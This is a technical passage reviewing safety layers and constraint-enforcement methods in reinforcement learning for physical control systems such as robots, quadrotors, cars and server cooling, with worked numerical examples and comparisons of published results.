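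In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the layer on a wider range of problems, using six simulated tasks, five random seeds and TD3, a successor of DDPG. The table gives the average percentage of steps that violated a constraint after training. The last column shows their own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer.

| Task | No constraint (%) | Safety layer (%) | Unrolling Safety Layer (%) |
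|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.34 | 12.73 | 0.63 |
| Cart-pole with a limit on rotation speed | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.00 |
| Quadrotor confined to a region | 48.40 | 18.79 | 0.17 |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 5.41 | 5.17 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm avoiding a cube | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.17 |
| Car in traffic | 3.81 | 2.59 | 0.85 |

The safety layer had fewer violations than the unconstrained policy in all six tasks, but still far more than zero. For the point robot, it barely changed the trained policy, which earned almost the same reward as the unconstrained one (13.64 against 13.65). During training, the robot arm violated its constraint in 12.89% of steps with the layer and 12.35% without it, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to errors in the linear approximation and to the one-step correction, which does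 not account for later risks.

These numbers are weak evidence of how well the 2018 method works as its inventors used it. The constrained quantity in all six tasks was a flag, 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so the layer had no distance or speed that rose gradually towards a limit. The training may also have differed. In *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), an earlier paper on the same software, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained the sensitivity network alongside the policy instead of on logs beforehand, because the states that a policy visits change as it learns. They switched the corrections on only after a warm-up period, because an untrained network would produce meaningless ones. A layer built this way can't prevent violations early in training, and the stated aim of the 2023 study was a safe final policy. The comparison does show that the layer performs poorly when a designer has only a violation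 flag and no logs.

The Unrolling Safety Layer replaces the linear model with a safety critic, a learned estimate of future constraint cost. It trains the policy with a penalty on that estimate, then improves each proposed action with up to 20 steps of gradient descent. Dalal and colleagues had rejected this kind of search in 2018, partly because it took too much computation. On the desktop computer used in 2023, it took 2.5 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.8 for their safety layer and 0.5 for the policy alone. That is well within the 10 milliseconds available to a controller that acts a hundred times a second.

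Both the penalty and the search were necessary for the four-legged robot. Violations occurred in 5.05% of steps with only the penalty and in 38.87% with only the search. The search works well if it starts near a safe action, and the penalty makes such a start more likely.

### Several limits at once

When a system has several signals, Dalal and colleagues calculate a multiplier for each one and apply only the correction with the largest multiplier. They justify this by assuming that at most one constraint is active, meaning that at most one signal is exactly at its limit after the best correction.

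Even under this assumption, the rule can pick the wrong constraint. Suppose a controller proposes to turn a single cooler down by 1 kW, and two sensors watch the room:

| | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1°C per kW | 2°C per kW |
| Distance below the limit | 0.5°C | 0.8°C |
| Largest permitted action | 0.5 kW | 0.4 kW |
| Multiplier λ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Change in the action, λ‖g‖ | 0.5 kW | 0.6 kW |

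The right answer is 0.4 kW, which puts sensor B at its limit and leaves A below. But the published rule selects A because it has the larger multiplier, so it allows 0.5 kW and sensor B ends 0.2°C above its limit. The correction is the multiplier times the sensitivity, so the constraint with the largest multiplier may not require the largest correction. Selecting the constraint that requires the largest change in the action gives the right answer whenever only one constraint is active. In the 2018 tasks the mistake probably had little effect, since the distances to different walls respond about equally strongly to the action.

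Near a corner, two constraints can be active together. Suppose the ball is 0.05 from its limit on one axis and 0.04 from its limit on the other, and the policy proposes to move it 0.1 towards both walls. The layer shortens only the second movement, to 0.04, and the ball goes 0.05 past its first limit. At the next step, the layer corrects the first axis and leaves the second uncorrected. If the policy keeps pushing into the corner, the ball can overshoot a limit by a full step of 0.1, which equals the margin in the Ball tasks. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems, so either the movements were smaller or the policy didn't keep pushing into the corner.

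Correcting for constraints one at a time can violate a constraint that was already met. Suppose that the room with two coolers has a second rule, intended to prevent condensation, that the first cooler must be turned down by at least 0.5 kW. The layer first changes (0.6, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.3) to meet the temperature limit. It then changes the action to (0.5, 0.3) to meet the second rule, which leads to 27.1°C, above the limit. The best action that meets both rules is (0.5, 0.25). *PoSafeNet* (2026) applies the same closed-form correction to several constraints in sequence and mixes the results, which makes the order of the constraints part of the design.

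Cesareo and colleagues instead solve the joint problem exactly. Their quadrotor has five constraints, four on its tilt and one that makes its rotational energy and tilt error decrease. The action is a torque with three components, so at most three independent constraints can be active at once. That leaves 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 combinations of zero to three active constraints. The program solves a small set of linear equations for each combination, discards any result that breaks a constraint, and keeps the remaining torque that is closest to the proposed one. Dalal and colleagues had suggested checking the combinations in this way for small problems. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,351 for 20 constraints and the same three-component torque.

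On the trajectory used for training, the exact solver kept roll, the sideways tilt, within its 60° limit. When the quadrotor started far from its path, roll reached 99.9° and stayed above the limit for up nine steps in a row. The solver had found a solution at every step, so the predicted roll was always within the limit and the prediction must have been wrong. Solving the correction exactly does little to help with such an error. One possible cause is that the motors couldn't produce the torque the correction required, since the calculation doesn't limit torque. A faster approximate solver did better in this test, with a maximum roll of 71.5° and at most three consecutive steps above the limit.

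When there are many constraints, a designer can merge them before calculating the correction. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merges them with the smooth substitute for the minimum that an earlier section applied to walls. The sensitivity of the merged quantity is a weighted average of the individual sensitivities, with the most weight on the nearest obstacle, so in a corner it points away from both walls. Because only one constraint remains, the short formula applies again, with a drift term and with a barrier function in place of the raw signal.

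The gain in speed is large. The average times per training step, in seconds, were:

| Method | 3 constraints | 10 constraints | 30 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged constraint, closed form | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| Numerical solver that handles batches | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| General-purpose optimization layer | 0.84 | 1.45 | 2.26 |

In a simulated navigation task with three obstacles, the agent avoided all of them throughout 1,000 training episodes and 200 test runs. However, Wang and colleagues assume that the designer knows the equations of motion, whereas the 2018 method learned its sensitivities from data. Merging also makes the controller more cautious as obstacles are added. With κ = 2, the setting they used, the merged value can be up to 0.55 below the true minimum for three obstacles and up to 1.70 below it for thirty. They demonstrated safety with three obstacles and used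 larger numbers of obstacles to measure speed. The method does not yet include limits on the action itself, which they name as future work.

### Training the policy through the correction

When the policy proposes (0.6, 0.7) and the layer executes (0.4, 0.3), the learning algorithm can treat the correction as part of the environment, as if the room had responded to (0.6, 0.7) in this way. Alternatively, it can treat the layer as the last part of the policy and calculate how each change in the proposal would change the executed action. This calculation is possible with the 2018 formula because the formula has a derivative almost everywhere. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains its policy through the correction, using a more general optimization layer.

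Both approaches lose information because the layer can turn different proposals into the same action. For example, (0.6, 0.7), (0.8, 1.1) and (1.0, 1.5) lie on a line parallel to the sensitivity vector (1, 2), and the layer corrects all three to (0.4, 0.3). They lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner isn't trained to prefer the proposal that needed the least correction. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and analyse how it affects each approach.

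If the correction belongs to the environment, the critic has to learn that all three proposals are worth the same. A perfect critic would be completely flat along this line and give the policy no direction in which to improve. Real critics are imperfect, and their errors can leave some slope that still helps the policy. If the correction belongs to the policy, the loss is built into the derivative:

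$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial\hat a}=I-\frac{g\,g^\top}{g\cdot g}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.4\\-0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the derivative matrix by (1, 2) gives zero, so the learner detects no change when the proposal moves along this line. Suppose the best action is (0.2, −0.1), which is well within the temperature limit and lies on the same line. To reach it, the policy would have to move its proposal straight back along the line, which is the only direction in which the derivative is zero.

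Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the correction is treated as part of the environment or the policy is trained through it. For algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and use a critic that rates only states, the individual training updates are also identical. The two approaches differ for algorithms such as TD3 that output a single action. They tested TD3 on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task, with seven training runs for each. Treating the correction as part of the environment worked clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Several runs that trained through the correction never produced a usable policy.

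Penalizing the size of the correction restores the missing information. If the penalty is the squared distance, it is 0.2 for (0.6, 0.7) and 1.8 for (1.0, 1.5), so training again favors proposed actions closer to the safe set. If the correction is part of the environment, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward. If it is part of the policy, the designer can add the distance to the quantity that training minimizes, or train a second critic to predict future penalties.

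With these changes, at least one version of training through the correction matched or beat the penalized alternative in every task. The second critic did better than the simple distance term in the three tasks where good performance and safety mostly coincided, since it can guide the policy into the interior of the safe set. The distance term can only bring the policy to the boundary, which was enough in the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. The penalty weight must be chosen carefully, because large weights on the reward penalty made the pendulum policy much worse.

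Training through the correction took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Most of the extra time went into a general-purpose optimization layer, which has to solve a problem and then differentiate the solution. The derivative of the closed-form correction is the small matrix above, so using this correction should avoid much of the extra time for systems where it is accurate enough.

Evidence is mixed on whether a policy trained with a safety layer learns to behave safely without it. In Spaceship-Corridor, the layer intervened less often as training went on. Cesareo and colleagues switched their layer off after training, and the quadrotor still followed its path with an average error of about 0.06 metres, compared with 0.16 for a policy trained without the layer. That test did not measure how often the quadrotor exceeded its tilt limit.

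In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), the safety layer still corrected about two fifths of a drone's proposed accelerations after training on the full dataset. Many of these corrections may have been unnecessary, because the constraint was stricter than needed to avoid a collision. Training with the layer helped the drone get through a narrow bend, whereas it stopped there when the layer was added only after training. But with larger training budgets, more drones reached their goal when the layer was added after training than when it was used during training.

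## What does the present value of a safety signal fail to show?

Suppose a robot is 0.2 metres from a wall and must stay at least 0.05 metres away. Its safety signal is within the limit, but the robot is moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second, and its brakes can take off at most 2 metres per second each second. With v for the speed and b for the maximum braking, the distance it needs to stop is

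$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{1^2}{2\times 2}=0.25\text{ metres}$$

Even if the robot immediately brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at about 0.45 metres per second. A robot standing still in the same place has the same signal but is in no danger.

A designer can allow for inertia by replacing the distance d with the distance that would be left after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2b). Written as a signal with an upper limit, the requirement becomes

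$$\frac{v^2}{2b}-d\le -0.05$$

| Motion at 0.2 metres from the wall | Stopping distance | Distance left after a stop | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 m | 0.20 m | yes |
| Approaching at 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.14 m | yes |
| Approaching at 1 m/s | 0.25 m | −0.05 m | no |
| Moving away at 1 m/s | 0 m | 0.20 m | yes |

The corrected signal still depends only on the state, if the state includes the speed. But the designer also has to know b. On a slippery floor that halves the braking, the stopping distance at 1 metre per second doubles to 0.5 metres. If the controller acts only every 0.1 seconds, the robot may travel another 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.

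### How long an action takes to affect the signal

In a *first-order* system, the action directly sets how fast the signal changes. In a *second-order* system, the action changes a speed or a flow, which then changes the signal. The controller sets the ball's velocity in Dalal and colleagues' Ball tasks, which makes them first-order, and the thrust in their Spaceship tasks, which makes those second-order. They present the ball as a stand-in for heat transfer and the spaceship for robot arms and cooling-water pumping, although they ran no experiments on heat or water.

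For a first-order system, the present value of a safety signal is nearly enough to keep the signal within its limit, because a strong enough action can stop the rise at once when the signal reaches that limit. In a second-order system, even the strongest action taken at that point may not stop the rise before the signal exceeds the limit.

We can see the delay in a simple simulation with steps of 0.1 seconds, where x is the position and a the acceleration:

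$$x_{t+1}=x_t+0.1\,v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+0.1\,a_t$$

The next position doesn't depend on the action, which first appears one step later, in x_{t+2} = x_t + 0.2v_t + 0.01a_t. A one-step linear model of this system therefore has a sensitivity of zero, and the closed-form correction divides by the sensitivity. If the acceleration acts throughout the step, as it does in reality, the sensitivity is still tiny, at 0.005 metres per unit of acceleration.

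Now let the robot coast towards the wall at 1 metre per second, with a controller that checks only the next distance and predicts it correctly:

| Distance now | Next distance if the robot coasts | One-step check | Distance left if it brakes fully now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.3 m | passes | 0.15 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m | passes | 0.05 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.1 m | passes | −0.05 m |
| 0.1 m | 0 m | fails | −0.15 m |

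The check first fails at 0.1 metres. Keeping the next distance at 0.05 metres would then require braking of 10, five times the maximum. The robot's last chance to stay within its limit was two steps earlier, at 0.3 metres.

Slow thermal responses cause the same problem. In the server room with one cooler, the hardware warms the air by 2°C per ten-minute step, and each kilowatt of cooling removes 0.5°C. Suppose the pipes and coils take time to cool, so that in each step the delivered cooling closes only a quarter of the gap to the commanded power. The room is at 26°C, the cooler is delivering 2 kW, and the controller orders the maximum of 8 kW. The next readings are 27.0°C, 27.25°C and 26.9°C. The room exceeds its 27°C limit even though the controller ordered full cooling a degree below it. If the cooler had been delivering 4 kW at 26°C, the temperature would have been steady. The thermometer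 shows 26°C in both cases, so the controller also needs a measure of the delivered cooling, such as the temperature of the supply air.

### When a margin is enough

Dalal and colleagues concede that in an arbitrary Markov decision process an action can have effects long afterwards, which might make it intractable to enforce a limit at every step. They argue that actions in the physical systems they consider have relatively short-term consequences, so adjusting one or a few actions is enough to keep a signal within its limit, as long as the designer leaves enough slack for inertia. They cite the Spaceship experiments, in which no run with the safety layer and a margin of 0.05 ended in a collision.

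This defence holds when the margin m covers the longest stop the system could need:

$$m\ge \frac{v_{\max}^2}{2b}+v_{\max}\,\Delta t$$

Here v_max is the highest speed towards the limit and Δt is the time before braking starts. Because the speed is squared, doubling it quadruples the braking part of the margin. With b = 2 and no delay, a margin of 0.05 metres is enough up to about 0.45 metres per second, but a robot that can reach 2 metres per second needs 1 metre. The Spaceship simulation also included damping, which slows the ship without thrust. Its results show that the margin was enough for the speeds in those tasks, but not that small margins deal with inertia in general.

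A fixed margin also has to be wide enough for the fastest approach, so it wastes space when the robot is slow. In a corridor 1 metre wide, a margin of 0.25 metres on each side leaves only half the width, even for a robot that is barely moving. With the stopping-distance signal, the required clearance grows with the robot's speed, so a slow robot can go close to the wall.

Many systems have no simple formula for the stopping distance. A car can steer as well as brake, and a walking robot may need several steps to recover its balance. The methods below replace the signal with a function of the whole state that accounts for what can still happen.

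### Barrier functions and safety indices

Some states are safe now but lead to a violation whatever the controller does. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *viability kernel* for the states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever, whatever the disturbances. For the robot and its 0.05-metre limit, the kernel contains the states from which the robot can stop with at least 0.05 metres left.

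A barrier function B marks out the kernel, or a smaller set inside it, by being non-negative there. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

$$B(x')\ge(1-\alpha)\,B(x),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

where x is the present state and x′ the next one. If B is non-negative now, this keeps it non-negative at the next step, and the same argument applies at every step after that. Engineers call this property *forward invariance*. The constant α sets how fast the system may approach the edge of the set. With α = 0.1, B may lose at most a tenth of its value per step.

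For the robot, B = d − v²/(2b) − 0.05 works. At 0.4 metres and 1 metre per second, B is 0.10. With α = 0.5, the next value must be at least 0.05. Coasting would reduce B to 0, so the controller has to brake, but braking at about 0.95 m/s², less than half the maximum, is enough. The robot therefore starts to slow down gently while it still has more than enough room to stop.

The raw distance minus 0.05 isn't a valid barrier function for this robot, because no available braking meets the condition when the robot is close to the wall at high speed. A designer has to show that some permitted action meets the condition in every state with B ≥ 0, which requires knowing the limits of the brakes and how each action changes B. If that knowledge is correct, the controller can keep the system in the safe set indefinitely.

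The equations of motion are often unavailable. In 2021, Zhao, He and Liu, in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the *implicit safe set algorithm*, which needs only a simulator that returns the next state for any action. It uses a safety index φ, which has the opposite sign to a barrier function, so a positive value is a warning. For a mobile robot avoiding an obstacle, the index is

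$$\varphi=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d$$

Here d_min is the smallest distance allowed, ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, and σ, n and k are positive constants. When the robot approaches, ḋ is negative and the last term raises the index. If the index is positive, the next action must reduce it by at least a set amount η, or bring it to zero. If the index is negative, it may rise no higher than zero.

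The constants have to suit the robot's brakes. For n = 1, the paper's design rule reduces to k ≥ v_max/b. With a top speed of 1 metre per second, a braking limit of 2 metres per second squared and σ close to zero, k must be at least 0.5, so at top speed the robot has to stay 0.55 metres from the wall. The stopping-distance signal requires only 0.30 metres. The index requires more distance because it makes the robot's speed fall in proportion to the remaining gap, so the robot brakes hard at first and then progressively more gently.

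The algorithm corrects a proposed action by searching outward from it in several random directions until it finds actions that satisfy the rule. It then finds the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions in each direction by repeatedly halving the interval, and picks the boundary point closest to the proposed action. Zhao and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the robot in a safe set if speeds and accelerations are bounded, the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning within those bounds, the time step is close to zero, and only one obstacle is critical at a time.

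They tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal or push a box past four hazards or pillars. Across five random seeds per task, the algorithm had no violations during training and earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of leading safe learning methods. The 2018 safety layer failed to reduce violations. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its linear approximation and to its use of the raw cost, which the robot may have no action to reduce. They illustrated the second problem with one unsafe state, in which no available action lowered an index based only on distance. When the index included the term for closing speed, some actions lowered it, and their number grew with k. A larger k also made the robot more cautious and reduced its reward.

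These results come from an algorithm that queried the simulator about the consequences of each action, so they don't show what happens when the simulator differs from the real robot. The queries took 98% of the computing time. Zhao and colleagues suggest a learned model as a faster replacement, and note that the method would then have to account for the model's errors.

A more recent alternative is to train a neural network as the barrier function. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, compared one with their own method, a safety critic, on a simulated four-legged robot. Under random pushes and noisy actions, the robot fell less often with the neural barrier function than under a policy with no safety layer, but more often than with the safety critic.

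### The worst value still to come

Reachability analysis gives each state the worst value that the signal will reach in the future if the controller acts as well as possible from now on. Let e(x) be the signal minus its limit, so that a positive number is a violation. Without disturbances, the reachability value is

$$V(x)=\min_{\text{policies}}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\;e(x_t)$$

If V(x) is zero or negative, some policy keeps every later reading within the limit. If it is positive, a violation is unavoidable, and V gives the smallest possible size of the worst one. The same quantity can be calculated one step at a time:

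$$V(x)=\max\Big\{e(x),\;\min_{a}V(f(x,a))\Big\}$$

The signal's worst value from now on is the worse of its present value and its worst value after the best next action. Jiang and colleagues also take the worst case over a chosen set of disturbances.

For the robot, the best policy is to brake fully, and V equals 0.05 − (d − v²/(2b)) whenever it approaches the wall. The calculation thus arrives at the stopping-distance signal without the designer having to think of it. At 1 metre per second, the three quantities compare as follows, with zero or less being acceptable in each column:

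| Distance to the wall | Present signal minus limit | Safety index (n = 1, k = 0.5) | Reachability value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | −0.55 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 m | −0.35 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 m | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 m | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

An exact reachability value allows as much freedom as safety permits, but it requires a model of the system, a bound on the disturbances, and a great deal of computation. A table with 50 values for each of six state variables has more than 15 billion entries. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V.

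Training needs one change, because repeating the update above doesn't always settle on a single answer. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 solves this:

$$V(x)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,e(x)+\gamma\max\Big\{e(x),\;\min_a V(f(x,a))\Big\}$$

Each round of updates now multiplies the error by at most γ, but discounting can make a state look safe when the danger is far off. Suppose that e will be −1 for the next 20 steps and 0.1 after that, whatever the controller does. The true reachability value is 0.1, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted value is about −0.10, which would wrongly mark the state as safe. With γ = 0.999 it is about 0.08, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. The discounted value approaches the true one as γ approaches 1.

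Jiang and colleagues applied the method to a car that must swerve around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road and return to its lane. Their signal combines the overlap between the car and the obstacle with a measure of how close the car is to skidding. They learned V from more than 300 test runs by five professional drivers, which they expanded to about 4.4 million recorded steps by mirroring and shifting the data. About 35% of the trajectories ended in collisions.

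In the learned values, the unsafe region around the obstacle extends further towards the oncoming car as the car's speed rises from 10 to 12 and 15 metres per second. This is consistent with simple physics, since a car that only brakes on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 needs about 17 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and about 38 metres from 15.

They then trained a steering policy in simulation with a limit on a cost derived from V, and compared it with a policy whose cost used only the present signal. In tests over ten random seeds, the policy trained on V reached the target point 40 metres beyond the obstacle in every run. The other policy reached it in 70% of runs, and in the rest it left the road or turned too far. The forward-looking value therefore helped with the recovery after the swerve. Neither policy hit the obstacle, so the experiment can't show whether the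 forward-looking value also prevents collisions.

The trained policy also drove a real car at about 15 metres per second, with electronic stability control switched off. The car's peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second, compared with 1.24 under a conventional planner with a tracking controller. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison provides little evidence about the benefit of reachability itself.

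The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to this policy. Its training limits the expected total cost, so individual steps may still be unsafe. The definition of V covers every disturbance in a set, but the training update uses only the next states in the recorded drives, so the learned V reflects the disturbances that occurred in those drives.

Rao and colleagues build the reachability value into the estimate of future reward by capping each action's estimated return at a scaled version of its safety value. An action that leads to failure then can't get a high estimate, however much reward it brings. They prove that, for a finite number of states and actions and under further assumptions, learning converges to a policy that stays in the viability kernel and earns the most reward possible there. This requires a large scaling factor. With γ = 0.99, the proof uses about 100 times the largest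 one-step reward, divided by the smallest margin that a safe policy leaves. Large factors can make training numerically unstable, so in practice the designer has to tune the factor.

Rao and colleagues used neural networks for larger problems and acknowledge that this loses the strict guarantee. They tested the networks on 11 simulated tasks, mostly walking and running robots, with a second policy that tried to disturb the robot. Each task had five training seeds and 300 test runs per seed. The highest average cost in any task was 0.03 ± 0.08, for a one-legged hopper. A comparison method left the policy unchanged and overrode its actions only near the edge of the safe set. It had no violations in the hopper task, but its reward was only about 1,170, compared with 3,267 for the new method. Rao and colleagues also criticize this kind of filter for intervening jerkily when a policy that ignores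 safety keeps steering towards the edge.

### Safety critics

A safety critic learns about the future from recorded outcomes. One version, which Zhang and colleagues use in their work on state-wise limits, is a discounted count of the violations that will follow from a state:

$$F^\pi(x)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1[e(x_t)>0]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. F is never negative, so it is zero only if every later state is safe. The learner can estimate F with the update F(x) ← c(x) + γF(x′), where c(x) is 1 if the present state is a violation and 0 otherwise. This requires only a record of which states were unsafe, not a model or measurements of distance or speed.

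The superscript π indicates that F describes one particular policy. If the robot is 0.4 metres from the wall at 1 metre per second and its policy never brakes, F is positive even though braking would still prevent a violation. The reachability value for the same state is negative because it is computed for the best possible response. A positive F can therefore mean that a violation is unavoidable or only that the policy is bad.

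The exact condition F ≤ 0 is also hard to check with a neural network, which rarely outputs exactly zero. With γ = 0.99, a single violation 500 steps ahead adds less than 0.007 to F, which is easy to mistake for estimation error.

Ju and colleagues predict whether a walking robot will fall within the next H steps, rather than at any point in the future. They label each recorded state 1 if the robot stayed up for that long and 0 if it didn't, and train five networks to predict the label. In training, a fall n steps away has a weight of 0.95ⁿ, because a more distant fall is weaker evidence that the present state was already bad. For a cautious estimate, they average the two lowest of the five predictions.

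The critic then acts like a barrier function. A safety layer corrects each action so that the predicted safety doesn't fall too quickly. Its closed-form correction resembles the 2018 one, but the denominator has an extra term that grows with the disagreement between the networks. This term keeps the correction from growing very large when the sensitivity is close to zero. It also weakens the correction when the critic's uncertainty is highest, which is questionable if the uncertainty comes from an unfamiliar and dangerous situation.

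Ju and colleagues trained the critic on flat ground in simulation and then tested it with stronger pushes, on both flat and uneven ground. They compared it with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor designed to trigger a protective backup policy:

| | Ju and colleagues, flat | SafeFall, flat | Ju and colleagues, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall | 30.0 steps | 12.1 steps | 24.8 steps | 16.8 steps |
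| Accuracy over the last five steps | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

At 50 steps per second, the new critic gave 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground instead of 0.24. That is a large gain for a layer that needs time to correct the robot's movement. But an accuracy of about 0.6 is low for a safety device, and the earlier warnings came with more false alarms.

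A short horizon H gives warnings too late, while the longest one Ju and colleagues tried, 50 steps, was harder to learn and made the robot overly cautious on unfamiliar ground. They recommend 25 steps, or half a second, but their table of settings lists 5, so it is unclear which horizon produced the figures above.

Another version used the simulator's equations to predict the next state, but on uneven ground with strong pushes, those equations no longer matched the robot's movement. At one point this version predicted that the safety value would drop to about 0.5 when it actually stayed near 1, and the layer made unnecessary corrections. The version that learned the effect of actions from data handled pushes better but did worse when random noise often disturbed the actions.

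Of these methods, a safety critic requires the least prior knowledge, but it does not guarantee that the robot will stay safe. Training it also requires examples of failure, which have to be collected in a simulator, from old records, or on equipment that can survive them.

### When harm adds up

The present value of a signal also does not show what happened earlier. Suppose a server's components age whenever the air is above 27°C, and the operator accepts 4 degree-steps of excess per day, where one degree-step is 1°C above 27°C for one ten-minute step. A reading of 28.5°C may be acceptable in the morning but not in the evening, depending on how much excess has already accumulated that day.

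To turn this total into a limit for every step, the designer adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the full budget d, here 4, and falls by the cost of each step:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-c(s_t,a_t),\qquad z_t\ge 0\ \text{ at every step}$$

The safety signal is −z, where z is the remaining budget, and its limit is 0. Because costs are never negative, once z falls below 0 it stays there, so keeping z non-negative at every step is equivalent to keeping the total cost within the budget. For a discounted total, the update is z_{t+1} = (z_t − c(s_t,a_t))/γ. Dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget to match the next step's costs, which count for less in the total.

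In the server room, the cost is the excess in the next reading, so the highest acceptable reading is always 27 + z:

| Time | Budget left | Highest acceptable next reading | Next reading | Cost | Budget after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 4.0 | 31.0°C | 28.0°C | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 12:10 | 3.0 | 30.0°C | 26.0°C | 0 | 3.0 |
| 12:20 | 3.0 | 30.0°C | 28.5°C | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 12:30 | 1.5 | 28.5°C | 27.5°C | 0.5 | 1.0 |
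| 12:40 | 1.0 | 28.0°C | 28.5°C (predicted) | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The controller could let the room reach 28.5°C at 12:20, but at 12:40 it has to reject an action with the same predicted reading and choose more cooling. The cool reading of 26.0°C did not offset the earlier heat, which is right for damage that doesn't heal.

The policy has to take z as an input, since two rooms at the same temperature may need different actions if their values of z differ. Adding z to the state makes the problem a Markov decision process again, because z summarizes everything about the past that matters for the budget.

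This rule is stricter than the usual cumulative constraint because it applies to each run separately, so runs that stay under budget can't offset one that exceeds it. But the variable z only tracks the remaining budget, and the controller still has to enforce z ≥ 0. If the designer only adds a penalty to the reward when z is negative, the policy may still exceed the budget whenever the reward is high enough.

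Inertia also affects the budget. Suppose the room is at 29°C with 2 degree-steps left, and full cooling lowers the temperature by only 0.5°C per step. At best, the next readings will be 28.5°C, 28.0°C, 27.5°C and 27.0°C, which use up 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 3 degree-steps. The budget is still positive, but the controller can no longer prevent it from running out. The controller has to reserve enough budget to cool the room, just as the robot has to reserve enough distance to stop.

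## What happens when the signal is binary, noisy, late or missing?

A controller does not always have a current, accurate number for each constrained quantity. Many simulators return only a flag, which is 1 if the system has broken a limit and 0 otherwise. If the limit is 27°C, the flag is 0 for both a server room at 20°C and one at 26.9°C, although the first has 7°C to spare and the second has 0.1°C.

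Some simulators return a cost that grows with the excess over the limit. A designer can also start the cost earlier, for example at 25°C:

| Reading | Flag | Excess over 27°C | Signal minus limit | Cost counted from 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0°C | 0 | 0 | −7.0 | 0 |
| 26.9°C | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| 27.1°C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 31.0°C | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Below the limit, the excess gives no more information than the flag. After a violation, it also shows how large the violation is. Only the last two columns distinguish 20°C from 26.9°C.

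A flag is particularly unhelpful to a safety layer because its sensitivity to the action is zero almost everywhere. For example, a little less cooling at 22°C doesn't change the flag. A flag is also the same for every violation, whatever its size. If a robot earns reward for speed and has a budget of 25 flagged steps per run, its best policy is to spend those steps at top speed, since a step at 1% over the speed limit uses as much of the budget as a step at twice the limit.

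### How benchmarks define the cost of a step

Safety-Gymnasium is a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In the eight tasks that Low and Kumar (2025) took from it for *TRACES*, each step has a cost of 0 or 1, and the budget is 25 per run. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, has both binary and graded costs. The cost is 0 or 1 for speeding, leaving the permitted region, hitting a solid obstacle and touching the ground with the wrong limb. It is graded for entering a hazardous region, where it grows with depth, and for exceeding a height threshold, where it grows with height. The graded costs are still zero until the robot reaches the limit.

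*SAMBA* (2020) uses a cost that starts to rise before its pendulum becomes unsafe. The unsafe angles are 20° to 30°, but the cost rises from −25° to a peak at 25°, and at 20° it is already 90% of its maximum. A pendulum at 0° is safe but incurs half the maximum cost, so a tight budget would also rule out safe behaviour.

The Real-World RL Suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020, uses only true-or-false constraints. In its simulated cart-pole and walking robots, the constraints apply to joint angles, joint speeds, posture and contact forces, among other quantities. A value of true means the constraint holds, whereas a cost of 1 means it is violated. By default, the suite adds these true-or-false values to the agent's observations, but a designer can switch this off and use them only to count violations.

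A coefficient between 0 and 1 tightens the constraints. At 1 the limits are standard, and near 0 the task probably has no solution. Tightening gives an earlier warning, but the warning is still binary. A designer who wants more detail could combine several binary flags. For the server room, flags at 25, 26 and 27°C would show which of four temperature bands the room is in.

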